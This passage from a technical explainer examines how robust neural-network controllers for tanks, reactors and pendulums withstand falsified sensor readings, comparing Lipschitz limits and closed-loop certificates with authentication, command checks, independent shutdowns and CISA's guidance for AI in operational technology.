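A tighter limit on the controller's gain would keep the guarantee meaningful for larger false readings, but it would also weaken the feedback. Suppose the heated tank's thermometer can report anything within 50 °C of the setpoint. A controller that multiplies the reading by a constant gain would need a gain below 20/50 = 0.4 to prevent any false reading from producing full heat. The warm liquid would then leave the tank more than 12/1.4 = 8.6 °C too warm, enough to set off the limit alarm without any attack.

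Engineers can also limit a controller's sensitivity through its structure. In the reactor controller designed by Bloor and colleagues, the network can only choose PID gains within fixed bounds, but the bounds are wide. In the loop that controls concentration, the proportional gain can be anywhere from −5 to 25, whereas a conventional PID controller tuned for the same task used 3.09. A false reading that moved the gain to 25 would make the loop respond about eight times as strongly as the conventional controller, and one that made the gain negative could push the concentration the wrong way. Narrower bounds would also have ruled out some good control, because the reactor's response reverses near its maximum concentration and the gain may have to change sign there. The tests included ordinary measurement noise but no deliberately chosen errors.

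### Certificates for the whole loop

A bound on the command doesn't yet say how far the plant will move. A closed-loop certificate does, because it covers the controller and the plant together. Suppose a network behaves like the tank's low-gain controller on true readings and has Lipschitz constant L. An error of up to ε can then change the heater's output by at most Lε. If the tank is within Lε/3 of its setpoint at one step, its deviation at the next is at most

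0.7 × Lε/3 + 0.1 × Lε = Lε/3

The tank's temperature therefore cannot leave this range, whatever errors the attacker chooses. With ε = 1 °C, the limit is 2 °C for L = 6 and 0.67 °C for L = 2. L cannot be lower than 2 because the network has to reproduce the low-gain controller's response to real temperature changes.

Larger networks and nonlinear plants need a computer to find and check such a proof. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, did this for a simulated pendulum that a motor holds upright. They trained the controller together with a storage function, an energy-like measure of how far the system is from rest. During training, they searched for states and disturbances that broke the proof's conditions, because random samples can miss very thin regions where they fail. A separate program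 then verified the conditions over a whole region.

The certificate applies if the pendulum starts in that region and the outside torque on it never exceeds 0.075 newton metres, a tenth of the motor's limit. The pendulum then stays in the region, and its total squared deviation cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance plus an allowance for where it started. The certified region was 78 times as large as one from an older method, mostly because of better verification. With the original controller and storage function, the new program certified a region 51 times as large, and training enlarged that by about half. The calculation took 32 minutes instead of about two seconds.

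Junnarkar and colleagues assume that the controller reads the pendulum's angle and speed exactly. The disturbance they bound is a torque, so the certificate does not cover false readings. The word "adversarial" in the title refers to the search for counterexamples during training.

The reactor study certifies a neural copy of a model predictive controller. The researchers first designed the original controller to keep the reactor within its limits even if every command was wrong by up to 0.05 mol/L, a tenth of the command range, and a further disturbance moved the concentrations by up to 0.001 mol/L per step. They then had to show that the copy was never further off than 0.05. For any state near a training point,

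copy's error ≤ error at the training point + (L of original + L of copy) × distance to that point

The copy could differ from the original controller by at most 0.01 at the training points. With Lipschitz constants of 3.15 and 3.5, every state then had to lie within 0.006 mol/L of a training point, which required 6.4 million points. Under these conditions, the copy has the same guarantee as the original controller that the concentrations stay within their limits and return close to their targets. In 16,000 simulated steps, it broke no limits and its largest error was under 0.001.

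The copy computed a command in 0.59 milliseconds, about 35 times as fast as the original, which took 20.73. This reactor needs a new command only every half minute, so the speed would matter more on cheap hardware or in a faster process. The method's main drawback is the number of training points it needs before deployment. At the same spacing, a fifth measurement would multiply that number by more than 60, which makes the method impractical for a controller with thirty inputs. The robustness margin also restricts the original controller. In the paper's second example, a drone moving vertically, the margin shrinks the permitted altitude range by 31% and the speed range by 37% at the end of the planning horizon.

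The guarantee also depends on the original controller's Lipschitz constant, which the researchers estimated by sampling 10,000 points instead of proving a bound. The paper lists measurement noise among the disturbances its method can cover, but in the reactor example the disturbance acts on the concentrations themselves. Even if the copy were perfect, a sensor error of about 0.014 mol/L (0.05/3.5) could use up the whole margin for wrong commands. That is less than 4% of each concentration's permitted range, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can falsify the readings by more than that.

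### Errors that nobody intends

Drift, miscalibration and electrical noise also cause small errors, so a robust controller can be useful even in a plant that is never attacked. Brau and colleagues call adversarial examples the worst-case version of noisy inputs and note that their analysis applies whether or not anyone intends the error. But they add that small adversarial errors rarely arise by chance. The importance of the worst case in ordinary operation therefore depends on how close ordinary errors come to it.

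In the tank with thirty thermometers, the averaging controller and the mixed controller behave identically on true readings, but the mixed one is 15 times as sensitive to each thermometer. The table shows how far from the setpoint each tank settles when every thermometer is wrong by exactly 1 °C.

| Errors in the thirty thermometers | Averaging controller | Mixed controller |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same direction | 0.67 °C | 0.67 °C |
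| Each up or down at random | about 0.12 °C | about 1.8 °C |
| Worst combination | 0.67 °C | 10 °C |

If all the thermometers drift together, the mixed controller's extra sensitivity does no harm, because most of the errors cancel. Independent miscalibration reveals the weakness but makes it look smaller than it is. About one mixed-controller tank in 190 would end up more than 5 °C off, and only about one in 540 million would be off by the full 10 °C.

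Two controllers with the same worst case can also behave very differently under ordinary errors. Suppose a third controller uses only two of the thermometers and sets the heater to −16 times one reading plus 14 times the other. Its worst case is also 10 °C. But if each thermometer is off by 1 °C in a random direction, the errors are opposite half the time, so half of the tanks using this controller would settle 10 °C from the setpoint, and an engineer would notice its sensitivity almost immediately.

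Experiments also show only a loose connection between robustness to simple errors and robustness to errors computed from a controller's network gradients. In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) used five common algorithms to train controllers for five simulated robots, then tested them with both kinds of error. Some of the simple errors resembled miscalibration, making each reading too large or too small by up to a set percentage. TD3 was one of the two algorithms least affected by simple errors, but one of the two most sensitive to computed errors in the readings. DDPG did badly with both.

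This is moderate evidence that tests with ordinary errors can pick the wrong controller. Most of the algorithms performed similarly under computed errors, and one robot accounted for much of the difference. Liu and colleagues also warn against comparing the two sets of results directly, because they measured error size differently in each. The battery study gives clearer evidence, since computed errors eliminated the controllers' savings at sizes where random errors had no significant effect.

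A controller with a low worst-case figure will behave well under any error of that size, whatever its cause. Ordinary errors may still be harmless when the figure is high, so an engineer concerned only with drift and noise may learn more from testing the controller with realistic drift and noise, which takes much less work than certifying it.

### What other defences limit

Robust training limits how strongly a controller responds to a given error. Other defences limit the error, the command or the state of the plant.

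| Measure | What it limits | Unlimited writes | Stealthy attack | Partial compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training or a Lipschitz limit | Response to a small error | No help | Reduces the damage, but not the hidden error | Helps most where honest sensors keep errors small |
| Authenticated measurements | Which readings the attacker can alter | Removes the access on protected channels | Limits the hidden error, even if authentication is only occasional | Keeps more channels honest |
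| Independent sensors | Distance between a false reading and the truth | Help only if the attacker cannot reach them | Expose slow drift away from the truth | Help if they respond to the same part of the plant |
| Range and rate checks on commands | Size and speed of commands | A range check caps the harm; a rate check delays it | Same | Same |
| Separate safety shutdown | State of the plant | Caps the harm near the trip point | Same | Same |

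Authentication shows that a message was not altered after it left the sensor, but not that the value in it is true. A heat source held against the thermometer would produce a false reading with a valid authentication code. Old equipment is another obstacle. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) covers running plants without trusting users or devices merely because they are on the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* reports that, according to the guide, plants cannot simply adopt office-network methods because they have legacy systems and must keep running.

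*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) placed a check on commands in an isolated part of the controller's own processor and tested it on an anti-lock braking system. The check uses a model of the physical system to calculate which commands make sense, so it can catch an attacker who has altered the controller's code or settings. But it assumes that the sensor data arriving over the network are genuine. If the tank's thermometer falsely reads −15 °C, full heat is the sensible response, and a check of this kind would let it through.

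A fixed limit on commands, such as the earlier restriction of the tank's heater to between −12 and +12, works even when the readings are false. A rate check gives less protection. If the heater could change by only 2 units per step, an attacker with unlimited write access would need ten steps instead of five to overheat the tank by 8 °C, but could still approach 20 °C. The delay might give operators time to act, but the rate check would also slow the controller's response to a real disturbance.

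### Where to spend the money

Some researchers, such as Raff and colleagues, think most organisations should fix their ordinary security problems before paying for robust models. For a plant, this means spending first on authentication and interlocks, which automatically block or stop dangerous operation. The opposing argument is that attackers can often still introduce small errors into sensor readings despite these defences, so the controller should be able to withstand them.

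The tank example supports parts of both arguments. Suppose the tank has a separate shutdown that switches the heater off when the true deviation passes 10 °C. The shutdown has its own thermometer and doesn't share its readings with any other system. Suppose also that the original controller is the network that a tiny error can push to any heater command, and that its robust replacement behaves like the low-gain controller even under attack.

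| What limits the attacker | Fragile network | Robust replacement | Fragile network with shutdown | Robust replacement with shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 °C | 20 °C | 11 °C | 11 °C |
| Residual alarm and limit alarm | 14 °C | 4 °C | 10 °C | 4 °C |
| Honest second thermometer and limit alarm | 8 °C | 0.67 °C | 8 °C | 0.67 °C |

Only the shutdown helps against an attacker with unlimited write access. The figure is 11 °C instead of 10 because one last step of full heat can carry the tank past the trip point. The robust controller helps much more against a silent attacker, who has to avoid triggering the shutdown. If a second thermometer reports the true temperature, the shutdown makes no difference, because the limit alarm already stops the attacker at 8 °C.

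A plant with open networks and no independent shutdown should fix those problems first. They expose it to crude attacks that work on any controller, and the fixes will still be useful if the plant later replaces its controller. The case for robustness is strongest where a plant already has good sensors and alarms and is about to install a learned controller. At that stage, a Lipschitz limit may reduce accuracy only slightly. The reactor network copied the original controller almost perfectly under such a limit, although it had only four inputs and the original was fairly smooth.

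A plant may also be able to avoid the work of making a network robust by using a conventional controller with a moderate gain, which already has a known, low sensitivity. The network's extra performance has to justify that work.

### What the official guidance asks for

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is closer to the case for interlocks. It advises operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs, and to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Where AI updates control logic, the guidance recommends that a person step in at points defined by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state. It also recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and testing a system outside production before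 testing it with real hardware.

The agencies want operators to include adversarial inputs in their threat models and to update those models regularly. But their guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't limit a controller's sensitivity or specify how large an input error the controller should withstand. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems rather than industrial ones.

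One of its main safeguards is a set of thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. On the tank with an uncompromised second thermometer, switching from the fragile network to the integral controller would cut the worst case from 8 to 1.15 °C. If the attacker had unlimited write access, switching would not help, because the integral controller would act on the same false readings. The switch also has to happen in time, and a threshold based only on the network's performance may miss an attack. It would have missed the one in the driving experiment, where the car kept nearly all its reward while breaking the speed limit.

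The guidance also says that, as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection that catches more sophisticated faults. This could make a plant less safe if the detector is a fragile neural network that replaces the setpoints instead of running alongside them.
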